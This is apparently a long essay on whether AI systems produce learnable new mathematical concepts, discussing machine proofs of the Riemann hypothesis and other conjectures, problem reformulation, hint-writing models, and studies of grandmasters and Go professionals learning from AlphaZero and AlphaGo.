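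In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) also draws a comparison with games, suggesting that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after the AlphaGo move that astonished Go experts in 2016. As Griffiths pointed out, such a move may have no idea behind it, only a long calculation. The Riemann proof is easier to judge because a proof includes its reasons, and people can search them for an idea.

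### Two proofs of one theorem

Claude and a person have both proved another result about the zeta function, which allows a cleaner comparison. In August, an internal Anthropic version of Claude proved that more than 67.25% of the nontrivial zeros are simple (have multiplicity 1) and have real part 1/2. November's proof has since shown that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2, but the August and September proofs are still useful for comparing methods.

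Anthropic lists Claude as the paper's author and credits it with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the work, and Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result and set it in context. According to a separate Anthropic account, one session of Claude coordinated the work. It made sixty launches and started over with a record of what had failed. It hit a barrier in two waves of attempts, then followed new directions from the day's findings. It also had its results refereed on the assumption that they were probably wrong.

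This looks a lot like search, but it differs from trying one arrangement of dominoes after another on the chessboard with missing corners because failed attempts informed later ones. We would need to look at the final proof to tell whether the search also changed Claude's vocabulary, as Asvin G. says mathematics sometimes requires.

The number theorist Youness Lamzouri published another proof on 2 September, about three weeks after Claude's paper. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, calls Claude's argument technically intricate and says its main mechanism is "not immediately transparent". Claude had turned Weil's Hermitian form, a standard tool of the subject, into a finite matrix, then combined an inequality about matrices with a calculation over the zeros.

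Lamzouri replaced the entire matrix framework with one inequality about Hilbert spaces, which are spaces that can have infinitely many dimensions but still have lengths and angles. This let Lamzouri apply an existing theorem about the spacing of zeros directly. The new proof is shorter and, in Lamzouri's view, conceptually simpler.

Claude found a proof first, and a person, Lamzouri, found the more compact concept. Claude's argument was hard to follow because of its extra machinery, much as the FreeCell transcript was hard to follow because of its shorthand. But Lamzouri had an advantage, since it is easier to simplify a proof once someone has shown that the theorem is true and how one might prove it.

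### The Unique Games construction

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence that a model can produce something new. A unique game is a puzzle in which each rule connects two variables, and the value of either one determines the value of the other. For example, a rule might require B to have the colour after A's in the repeating order red, green, blue. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve by trying each colour for A and following the rules from there.

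The problem becomes hard when a few rules have to fail. Suppose we know that either 99% of the rules can hold together or at most 1% can. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, says that it is NP-hard to decide which case holds, provided the variables can take enough different values. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Many other results depend on this one. A well-known example concerns splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

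OpenAI released the proof in October. Dana Moshkovitz considers its construction completely new, and this opinion is credible because Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years and knew the constructions people had tried. The opinion is also evidence against the idea that models succeed only where existing tools are sufficient, since specialists had been using those tools on the problem for over twenty years.

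But a new construction isn't necessarily a new concept. This one would count as an abstraction if it turned out to be one case of a general method that also worked on other problems, but Moshkovitz's remark doesn't show whether it is.

There is already some evidence of this kind for the Riemann proof. Liu reports that on 29 November two preprints, one by Liu and one by AxiomMath, extended the result to more general zeta functions, which belong to larger number systems such as the numbers a + b√2 with a and b fractions. Both preprints adapt the theta-lift strategy, but in substantially different ways. So far, though, Liu and AxiomMath have applied it only to close relatives of the original problem, whereas the concept of a group connected subjects that had seemed unrelated.

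### Depth, breadth, compactness and reach

The Riemann proof looks deep because the longest chain of files in its original code, each importing the one before, has 203 files. This number can't be compared with the counts of layers in Mathlib, because one file can contain many layers of lemmas. The proof also isn't clearly beyond human mathematics, since the published work formalised in *FormaTheoria* is very deep too.

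The chain of theta lifts gets longer without limit as x grows, which makes it seem deeper still. But every link follows the same pattern, as in the tower of powers of ten, so a reader who understands how one lift leads to the next doesn't have to study the rest. The size of the spaces is also easy to describe. For x equal to a million, Liu's construction starts from a space with at least 10³⁰ dimensions, yet the formula for that number fits on one line.

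The Riemann proof's best claim to exceed what any one person does is its breadth. It spans the fields on Zador's map, and Alpöge, a number theorist who helped to find the proof, admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of it. Each part still seems to use concepts that some specialist knows. The same was true of the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Moshkovitz's judgement of the Unique Games proof concerns its novelty, not its breadth.

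None of these proofs shows a machine describing something more compactly than people can. For the result about two thirds of the zeros, the human proof is shorter. For the Riemann hypothesis, there was no human proof to compare, and the first machine proof was more than 200 times longer than it needed to be. The idea behind that proof can be stated in a few sentences, but making it work still takes 600 pages of estimates.

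The published explanations suggest that specialists can learn the concepts in these proofs. Lamzouri understood Claude's August proof well enough to replace its framework, and Moshkovitz understood the Unique Games construction well enough to see that it was new. The Riemann proof is a less clear case, because AI systems helped write both Liu's account and Rubinstein's guide. Zador thinks people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads, and hundreds of pages of estimates are too long for that. A good test would be whether a number theorist without AI assistance could use a chain of theta lifts to prove something that neither Alpöge nor Claude had considered.

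## When restating a problem makes it harder

Much of the Riemann proof consists of replacing one problem with another whose solution also solves the first. A more abstract version can look like progress, but it only helps if someone can solve it, and Rubinstein's guide doesn't fully prove any of its thirteen hypotheses. So a model that restates a problem in terms people find hard to follow may have found a better concept or just made the problem harder.

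### Reductions

Computer scientists use reductions to compare how hard problems are. A reduction from problem A to problem B turns any question of type A into a question of type B whose answer gives the answer to the original. Anyone who can solve B can then solve A, so B is at least as hard as A, apart from the work of translation.

Suppose problem A is to decide whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no link joins two points of the same colour. A computer can do this quickly by colouring any point red, its neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, repeating this for each separate piece of the network. Two colours are enough unless some link then joins two points of the same colour.

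Now suppose B asks for the fewest colours that are enough. Answering B also answers A, since we can check whether the number is more than two. But B is NP-hard, so restating A as B replaces a problem that can be solved quickly with one that nobody knows how to solve quickly on large networks.

Comparing the difficulty of a problem before and after restating it means little unless one also counts the effort of restating it. For example, one could turn any yes-or-no question into "Is this number 1?" by solving the question first and then writing down 1 for yes or 0 for no. The new question is trivial only because restating the original required solving it.

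Moving to a more general problem can still make sense if people have better tools for it. Engineers often turn timetabling problems into huge logical formulas, because programmers have spent decades improving the software that solves such formulas.

### The inventor's paradox

It is sometimes easier to prove more than one needs. The mathematician George Polya called this the inventor's paradox. Cut the Knot's *Inventor's Paradox* quotes his statement that "the more ambitious plan may have more chances of success", provided it rests on some vision of what lies beyond the immediate problem.

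A University of Washington exercise gives a good example. It concerns the sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

Suppose we want to prove that this is below 2 for every n. We would naturally use induction, proving the claim for n = 1 and then showing that if it holds for some number k, it also holds for k + 1.

Induction fails here because the claim, though true, is too weak to prove each step from the one before. If we know only that the sum up to k = 9 is below 2, it could be 1.999, and adding the next term, 1/100, would take it to 2.009.

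The stronger claim that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n does. For n = 1 it says that 1 is at most 1. If it holds for k = 9, the sum is at most about 1.889, and adding 1/100 gives about 1.899, which is below the new limit of 1.9. In general, the limit rises at each step by

1/k − 1/(k + 1) = 1/(k(k + 1))

This is more than the new term, 1/(k + 1)², so the sum never exceeds the limit. Since 2 − 1/n is always below 2, the original claim follows.

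The University of Washington's *CSE 311 Lecture 16* describes the general method of proving a claim P by finding another claim Q that implies P, is true for the first number, and is true for each later number if it is true for the one before. The lecture says that finding Q takes "a creative leap". Many stronger claims are useless. For instance, the claim that the sum stays below 1.6 is stronger than the original but becomes false at the 22nd term.

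Cook gives an example from calculus in *Making a problem easier by making it harder*. The area under the curve sin(x)/x from zero to infinity is hard to find directly. Cook multiplies the curve by e^(−αx), which turns one problem into infinitely many, one for each value of α. Differentiating with respect to α removes the x from the denominator and leaves an integral with a known value, −1/(1 + α²). Integrating that value with respect to α gives an area of π/2 − arctan α, and setting α to zero gives the original area, π/2.

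These examples are consistent with the rule that B is at least as hard as A, because that rule compares the best possible methods for each problem, while people and models have only the methods they can find. Adding one line to any proof that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n gives a proof that it is below 2, so the shortest proof of the weaker claim can't be much longer than the shortest proof of the stronger one. The stronger claim only makes a proof easier to find, so we can't judge from the length of a finished proof whether a restatement helped.

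### What a translation costs

A reformulation pays when

translating + solving the new problem + translating back < solving the original

Polya's *How to solve it*, a guide to problem-solving first published in 1945, works through an equation that shows all the parts:

8(4ˣ + 4⁻ˣ) − 54(2ˣ + 2⁻ˣ) + 101 = 0

The only hard step is thinking to write z for 2ˣ + 2⁻ˣ. This substitution turns the equation into 8z² − 54z + 85 = 0, and the quadratic formula gives z = 5/2 or z = 17/4. The first value gives x = 1 or −1, and the second gives x = 2 or −2.

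Polya adds that every step must be convertible, meaning it also works in reverse. Squaring both sides of √x = x − 2, for example, gives a quadratic with solutions 1 and 4, but only 4 solves the original. A restated problem can therefore be easy to solve and still give wrong answers to the original.

Whether restating a problem helps also depends on the problem's size. Aenugu discusses logarithms, which John Napier introduced because long multiplications were tedious and led to mistakes. Multiplying two seven-digit numbers by hand takes 49 single-digit multiplications and a long addition. A table of logarithms reduces this to looking up both numbers, adding their logarithms and looking up the answer. But using the table to multiply 6 by 7 would take longer than multiplying them directly. Napier's roughly twenty years of work on the tables would not have been worthwhile for a single multiplication,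 but astronomers and navigators used logarithms for centuries.

A solver usually doesn't know beforehand how much computation a restatement will take. Aenugu suggests tracking progress per unit of computation and looking for a new representation when it stays low for a long time. Slow progress is a reason to try a restatement, but it doesn't show which one will work.

### Restating the Riemann hypothesis

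Before November, mathematicians had many statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and no proof of any of them. One of the best known is an inequality that Guy Robin published in 1984. Let σ(n) be the sum of all the numbers that divide n, so that σ(6) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if

σ(n) < e^γ × n × ln ln n

for every n above 5,040, where e^γ is a constant of about 1.781. At 5,040 itself the inequality fails, because the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237. At 10,080 it holds, with 39,312 on the left and about 39,877 on the right.

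Robin's version is much easier to explain than the original, since it needs no complex numbers or zeta function. It also gave people a new way to look for a counterexample, but it didn't lead to a proof in the next four decades. The numbers that come closest to breaking the inequality have many small prime factors, and whether they break it depends on exactly how the primes are distributed, which also makes the original problem hard. In the end, Robin's inequality followed from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis rather than leading to it.

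The argument that worked also starts from a restatement, a bound on a weighted sum over primes. Mathematicians had known for over a century that a bound of this kind was equivalent to the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude added a way to prove the bound.

### A wrong turn at the first move

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {6, 10, 15} or the set of all primes. Restating the problem one way made it harder, while restating it another way helped. Mathematicians measure a primitive set by adding up 1/(a ln a) for every number a in it.

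In 1966, Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in the set is at least x, the total is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The mathematician Jared Lichtman had proved the best known upper bound, about 1.399.

Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to the model and got a proof from a single prompt. Terence Tao says in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that the people who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

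University of Seville's *Erdös primitive set conjecture* outlines the usual first step, which goes back to Erdős in 1935. Each number a in the set is replaced with a family of its multiples, a × b, where b has no prime factor smaller than the largest prime factor of a. The family of 6 is 6, 18, 30, 42 and so on, which is one in twelve of all whole numbers. In a primitive set, these families never overlap, so their shares of the whole numbers add up to at most 1. For sets of large numbers, comparing each share with 1/(a ln a) then limits the sum of 1/(a ln a) to about 1.78, which is e^γ, the constant in Robin's inequality.

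But the families also fail to overlap for some sets that aren't primitive. In the set {3, 6}, for example, 3 divides 6, but the family of 3 contains only odd numbers and the family of 6 only even ones. The argument therefore proves its limit for a larger class of sets, and *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) points out that the conjecture is false for this class by a factor of e^γ. The inventor's paradox didn't help here, because the stronger claim people had moved to was false.

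Lichtman got down to 1.399 by also using the second-largest prime factor. In the discussion under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, a page on a website that collects Erdős's problems, Lichtman describes a plan to extend this to the k largest prime factors. The plan led to a complicated optimisation problem with a k-dimensional integral, so each improvement would have made the translated problem harder.

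The new proof is easiest to explain with chains of numbers in which each number divides the one before, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain. If a random process generates the chain, the probabilities that it includes each number in the set add up to at most 1. To prove the conjecture, it is enough to find a process whose chain includes each large number n with probability about 1/(n ln n).

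Erdős's first move corresponds to always dividing a number by its largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. In reverse, chains grow upwards from 1 and hit some numbers n with a probability of only about 0.56/(n ln n). This gives the old limit of 1/0.56, or about 1.78.

The new process chooses the divisor at random. From 12, it divides by 3 with probability 0.44, and by 2 or 4 with probability 0.28 each. In general, it divides n by each power of a prime p that divides n with probability ln p / ln n. These probabilities add up to 1 because n is the product of its prime factors. When run in reverse, the process hits n with a probability very close to 1/(n ln n), and the extra factor disappears.

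*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Tao, 2026), a blog post about the paper, explains why this restatement is a good one. A limit holds for all primitive sets if and only if a suitable random process exists, so the translation loses nothing. It also replaces a claim about every primitive set with a search for a single process.

Strengthening the claim did work for a closely related problem about 2-primitive sets, in which no number divides the product of two others. *A generalization of primitive sets and a conjecture of Erdős* proves a stronger inequality for these sets, and the result people wanted follows easily from it. The matching inequality for ordinary primitive sets is false.

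### Who restated the problem

People describe the mathematicians' wrong turn in different ways. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) reports that several commenters said mathematicians had begun by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability, while GPT kept the original language. Yet Tao and his coauthors now explain GPT's method with random chains, which are also probabilistic.

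On Bloom's page, Tao first suggested that earlier researchers had moved the problem to a continuous setting, while the model stayed with whole numbers. Another commenter objected that the older arguments, including Erdős's, weren't continuous. Tao then said that those arguments mainly tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new method uses all of its prime factors. This last explanation seems best, because it accounts for the lost factor of 1.78.

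Tao had also wondered whether the model had been lucky, since people report successes more often than failures. Arb Research then ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times, asking it not to search the internet, and it claimed a proof in eight of them. In almost all of the runs, it tried to build a random chain, a technique that researchers in combinatorics, a neighbouring field, had used since the 1960s. So the model reliably made the same first move with a known technique, which fits the recombination view better than the idea of an alien abstraction.

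Alexeev and colleagues also used the method to prove a second conjecture from 1966, about chains of divisors, and a revised version of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which people had seen as a unifying theorem for the subject. It gave them a shorter proof that the primes have the largest total of any primitive set.

People did much of the translating back. Lichtman told Scientific American that the model's raw proof was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. Tao says the AI-assisted proofs contained the key innovation, but not quite in the framework the paper now uses. So the concept that other mathematicians can learn is partly the work of people.

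### Models that write hints before solving

Developers can also train models to restate problems. Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, trained one small language model to write "reasoning abstractions" and another to use them. An abstraction here is a short hint, such as a technique, a useful lemma or a warning about a common mistake. The training had three stages:

1. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote example hints by summarising several attempts at each problem. The researchers threw out any hints that gave away the answer or didn't help a solver.
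2. The first model learned to write similar hints.
3. In reinforcement learning, the first model's score was how often the second model solved the problem with its hint. The second model scored for correct answers only when it had a hint, so it gained nothing by learning to solve problems without one.

One problem is to find the probability that a random selection of the divisors of 2,025 has 2,025 as its least common multiple. The model's hint was to describe each divisor by its exponents. Since 2,025 is 3⁴ × 5², every divisor is 3ᵃ × 5ᵇ, with a from 0 to 4 and b from 0 to 2. The least common multiple is 2,025 if and only if some selected number has a = 4 and some selected number, perhaps the same one, has b = 2. A few lines of counting then give 109/128. The restatement is very helpful, but it is a standard technique that good students know.

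The table shows average accuracy on two American mathematics contests. AMC is the easier of the two. DAPO is a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't use hints.

| Solver | AIME 2025, no hint | AIME 2025, with hint | AMC 2023, no hint | AMC 2023, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 33.8% | 36.3% | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| After DAPO | 37.9% | 34.9% | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| After RLAD | 38.0% | 42.5% | 87.3% | 88.4% |

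Hints improved the results on both contests only after RLAD training. Before training, they lowered the solver's score by more than eight percentage points on the easier contest, where it was already doing well. Comparing the effort of applying a hint with the effort it saves predicts this drop, since an easy problem leaves little effort to save. Another possible reason is that the solver hadn't yet learned how to use hints.

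Qu and colleagues report a 44% improvement over DAPO on AIME 2025, but the gains in the table are smaller. The score rises from 37.9% to 42.5%, a relative gain of about 12%. Even with the best of four hints for each problem, it reaches only 48.3%, a relative gain of about 27%.

Qu and colleagues had also tested hints on school mathematics problems without any special training, and most combinations of models and hints brought no gain. Only long, detailed hints from o4-mini helped consistently, and only when the solver was capable enough to follow them. When they tried to train a single model to both write hints and solve problems with them, it quickly stopped proposing hints during reinforcement learning. So these models did not readily write useful abstractions or use them.

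The models were small, and the strongest models of 2026 may restate problems well without such training, as GPT-5.4 Pro did with primitive sets. But capable models can also make easy problems harder than necessary. Aenugu cites *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, a 2024 study by Xingyu Chen and colleagues, as evidence that reasoning models tend to spend too much computation on simple questions. Aenugu also notes that research like RLAD examines whether a model can write an abstraction of a problem, not whether the abstraction is new.

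### An equal-compute comparison

A solver with a hint may do better only because more computation has gone into the problem. Qu and colleagues tried to account for this by giving a solver without hints the same number of attempts as one that divided its attempts among several hints. With the largest number of attempts, the solver with hints got at least one right answer on 87% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 82% for the solver without hints.

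This comparison isn't quite fair because the two solvers had different training, and counting attempts leaves out the computation used to write the hints. AIME 2025 also has at most 30 problems, so a difference of five percentage points is only one or two problems.

Another of their experiments comes closer to what is needed. They gave hints from their small model to o4-mini, which had not trained with that model, and o4-mini's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 80.4% to 85.8%. The solver was the same with and without hints, but the comparison again left out the compute used to write the hints.

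A better way to measure whether a restatement helps would be to give the same independent solver the original problem and the restated one, with the same total computation for each, and compare how often it solves the original problem. If the solver gets 100,000 tokens for the original and writing the restatement took 30,000, it should get 70,000 for the restated version. Those 70,000 tokens also have to cover translating the answer back. If ten problems share one restatement, a tenth of the tokens used to write it should count toward each problem's total.

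The solver should be a different model from the one that wrote the restatement, because the writer may have already half-solved the problem. Researchers also need to check that the restatement doesn't contain the answer. Qu and colleagues did this by giving a model the hint without the problem, and accepted the hint only if all 16 attempts failed. This check is harder for proofs, because a restatement can include the difficult step without stating the conclusion. Testing a plain paraphrase of about the same length would also help, in case any extra text changes the solver's performance.

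Problem difficulty also matters. GPT-5.4 Pro already produces a claimed proof of the primitive set conjecture in most runs, so a restatement could hardly improve its success rate. A weaker solver or a smaller budget would leave more room for a difference. The solution has also been public since April, and newer models may have learned it in training, so the comparison would need problems with unpublished solutions.

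## Whether people can learn a machine's concepts

A hint that captures a useful idea should help a person as well as a model. If experts study a machine's concept and can then solve new problems that they couldn't solve before, the concept must contain something real. It must also have been beyond what they knew but within their capacity to learn. Researchers have tried this in chess, and Go players have been trying it informally since 2016.

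### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched it for concepts that even the best human players lacked, then tried to teach those concepts to people. The version published in the journal PNAS in 2025 labels this target M − H, where M is what machines know and H is what people know.

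AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction among these numbers, meaning a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying every activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They worked in four stages:

1. They looked for candidates in AlphaZero's plans. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many lines of play. Schut and colleagues took the line it judged best and a worse one, and searched for weights v such that v · z⁺ > v · z⁻, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at the same point in the better and worse lines. They preferred solutions in which most weights were zero.
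2. They kept only concepts that another network could learn. For each candidate, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept is especially strong. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to match the full version's moves in some of the prototypes, then checked whether it also did so in the others.
3. They kept only concepts that human play didn't seem to contain. They recorded AlphaZero's activations on its own games and on games between people, and worked out the main directions in which each set varied. A concept passed if directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games.
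4. They taught some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player solved some prototype puzzles, studied examples with AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles.

All four players did better on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The smallest gain amounts to about one more right answer, since each player had only a dozen or so puzzles at each stage. Schut and colleagues describe no control group in the 2023 paper, and they call the human study preliminary in the abstract of the published version.

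The study had no control group, so it is hard to say what the players learned. The last puzzles might have been easier, or the players might have warmed up. Players could also have noticed that AlphaZero's answers were often surprising, started to distrust the obvious move, and scored better without learning any particular concept.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess experiment in which learners practised two standard tactics, forks and pins, with moves that a program recommended. Some got no explanation of the moves, some got a placebo that sounded like an explanation but gave no useful information, and some got an explanation they could act on. All then took the same kind of test. A similar design would help test whether grandmasters learn AlphaZero's concepts. A comparison group could study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before trying the same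 final puzzles as the main group. Any extra gain in the main group would then come from the concept rather than from practice or exposure to AlphaZero's style.

Even so, the study is the best evidence so far that a machine can have useful concepts that experts lack but can learn. AlphaZero didn't get its concepts from human games, so the players can't have been merely relearning what people had taught it. The result fits the convergence argument and weakens the idea that people can't learn concepts that a machine forms without human examples.

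### Human Go after AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger sample, though nobody designed it as an experiment. As Filan noted, players have learned from strong programs by watching them play rather than by looking inside them. They had a lot to learn, because the best programs are far stronger than any human. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the two ratings are on the same scale, the best human player would win, on average, about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

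In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They simulated 58 billion game patterns with a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have played. Scientific American reports that the quality of human moves stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017.

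Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves on average contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones. Afterwards, new moves were associated with better play. This is a correlation, and Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have improved" human decisions.

Other evidence makes a causal effect more likely. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of how AI has affected elite chess players, also discusses earlier research on Go by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of moves started to rise when a strong program became freely available in early 2017. The improvement exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. *Computers and chess masters* also describes a natural control group of Go players in the Korean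 Army, who had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

But these gains could come from copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that professionals have chosen the same moves as a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy AI solutions and pass them on. A player can memorise an opening sequence without knowing why it works. If the gains came only from memory, they should disappear once a game reaches a position nobody has studied.

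In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied how parts of the board depend on each other, not just individual moves. They used a program to estimate which player would end up owning each part of the board, then placed an extra stone at random and recorded which areas' estimates changed together. By repeating this many times, they built a network of dependencies between groups of stones and contested areas. Their measure, strategic tension, is high when one move can affect many parts of the board at once.

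Go professionals since 2016 have played with more tension than those in the previous sixteen years, and their games are closer to those of the strong program Leela Zero. Their moves have not shifted in simple ways that might explain this, such as towards the edge or away from the opponent's stones. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that players have learned to leave more fights unresolved. Leaving fights unresolved is closer to a general idea than to a memorised sequence, because a player can apply it in any position.

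However, the change started too early for AlphaGo to be its only cause. Tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise after 2008, when programs weaker than AlphaGo were improving. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high since. High tension isn't in itself a sign of skill, since random play produces even more of it for most of the game. Human error rates climb through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while those of strong programs stay low. Players seem to have adopted the programs' approach without being able to handle its consequences as well as the programs do.

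### Digesting a proof

Mathematicians have many more machine results to learn from, and less practice in doing so. Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that they should care less about who proves a theorem first and more about what happens to the proof afterwards. He describes five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to accept and use it, and making it part of the standard theory. A result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" at the last stage, which he calls canonicalization.

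These stages used to go together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to develop a technique, then taught it to students, who wrote the textbooks, so solving problems was a reasonable stand-in for the other goals. Tao expects AI to break that link by producing correct proofs faster than people can explain, referee or absorb them. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), a report on the July lecture behind the essay, he mentions 100,000-line proofs that nobody understands. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came four months later, was over 170 times as long.

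Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that solving a famous conjecture is no longer good evidence, as it once was, that the solver has found a new concept. He quotes Daniel Litt on the answers that AI systems gave to ten research problems in February 2026. Litt says the human authors often came up with useful new objects and terms as they wrote their solutions, "while the models usually just plow ahead". If a model doesn't name its concepts, someone has to extract them from the proof before others can learn them.

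Clear writing doesn't guarantee that readers will learn, either. Tao says that AI-written mathematics spends too long on trivial steps and too little on the new ideas. It can also be too smooth. When people write a proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows where the author struggled, so readers know to slow down there. Tao was once very frustrated by Jean Bourgain's difficult papers, but he learned how Bourgain thought by working through them. An explanation that makes every step look equally easy could convince readers without teaching them anything.

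Canonicalization is the most demanding stage at which to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts, because other mathematicians have to use the idea in their own work. This tests whether the profession as a whole can learn it. The process is also very slow, since fifty years passed between Galois's definition of a group and Weber's.

Tao suggests that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Applied strictly, this rule would have delayed the Riemann proof's publication in journals, since nobody could explain all of it when it came out. But other people could start shortening it and writing guides to it only because Alpöge had released the code. The rule makes more sense for deciding when to count a proof as finished than when to share it.

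Some mathematicians think much of the digesting is still to come. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett reports that Alpöge thinks the proof shows that people still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty means "our setup is just dumb at the moment". McBurnett also reports that Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch imagine AI agents turning a huge library of machine-made mathematics into a form that suits people. Tao, by contrast, thinks AI tools can speed up canonicalization less than any other stage.

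### How the concepts themselves may change

Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist, expects machines to change which concepts mathematicians want. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* (2025), he says that a concept lets people fit a big argument into a small mind, often by reusing an intuition they already have. A machine that carries out routine arguments also saves mental effort, so people could use one instead of a concept. Venkatesh once helped build an elaborate set of concepts to find out whether a single number was positive or negative, and wouldn't have bothered if a machine could have done it. This is close to Aenugu's view that tedium drives people to form concepts, but it adds the worry that people spared the tedium may form fewer.

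Venkatesh compares two solutions to a problem solved by AlphaProof, another DeepMind program. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing once n is large enough. This happens only when a and b are both 1.

Venkatesh looked at remainders on division by a prime number p, as number theorists learn to do. Some algebra with logarithms suggested a difficulty when p divides ab + 1. Examining that case showed that ab + 1 would have to be a power of 2, and an argument about remainders on division by 4 finished the proof.

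AlphaProof worked directly with remainders on division by ab + 1. If a is 2 and b is 7, for example, ab + 1 is 15. Both 2ⁿ + 7 and 7ⁿ + 2 are multiples of 15 when n is 3, 7, 11 and so on, but not when n is 4, 8 or 12, so their greatest common divisor never becomes constant as n grows. Working with 15 means working with the primes 3 and 5 at the same time.

People like primes because ordinary algebra still works with the remainders left on division by a prime. With 15, which isn't prime, it can fail. 3 × 1 and 3 × 6 leave the same remainder on division by 15, but 1 and 6 don't, so one can't cancel the 3. Venkatesh concludes that arithmetic with primes stands out partly because it suits human minds, and that it needn't suit AlphaProof, whose limits are very different. But a trained number theorist can easily go from one solution to the other, so people can learn the different concept that AlphaProof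 used.

A different example, about groups, shows how a machine-friendly description can be very hard to teach. One can replace the usual four conditions with a single equation:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

Any operation with inverses that satisfies this equation for all x, y, z and u forms a group. A theorem-proving program called OTTER found a proof of about thirty lines, but Venkatesh challenges readers to work out how each line follows from the one before. Breaking the steps into smaller ones would make the proof too long to manage. Although the equation is compact and correct, Venkatesh could never use it in a course. A person can check that it holds for rotations of a square without understanding what a group is.

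Venkatesh thinks that reasoning machines could lead to mathematics being rewritten so completely that today's mathematicians and those of the near future would need great effort to understand one another. People have made mathematics hard for one another to understand before. In 1944, André Weil complained that his contemporaries' private languages threatened mathematics with the fate of Babel. Decades later, Brian Conrad wrote that nobody should ever again have to read the book containing that complaint, because algebraic geometers had rewritten the subject in another language. Two groups can therefore find each other unintelligible even when all their concepts are human.

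### What a failed lesson means

The AlphaZero study couldn't have found a concept that no person could learn. Before showing any concepts to grandmasters, Schut and colleagues discarded those that a weaker network failed to learn. This filter was sensible, since world champions have little time to spend on concepts that may be worthless. But it means that the study, which shows that some machine concepts are learnable, can't be used to estimate how many aren't.

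The search looked only for weighted sums of activations, so it could also miss concepts of another form. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They call the deeper representations alien. A simpler possibility is that the deeper layers, which are closer to choosing a move, have dropped information the network no longer needs.

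People may fail to learn a concept for at least three reasons: the explanation is bad, the supposed concept isn't real, or people are unable to learn it. Bad explanations are common. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) describes a test in which eight language models had to explain why a chess program preferred one move to another. Their explanations often relied on surface features of the position rather than ideas that carried over to other positions. If a pupil learned nothing from these explanations, that would be little evidence about the program's concepts.

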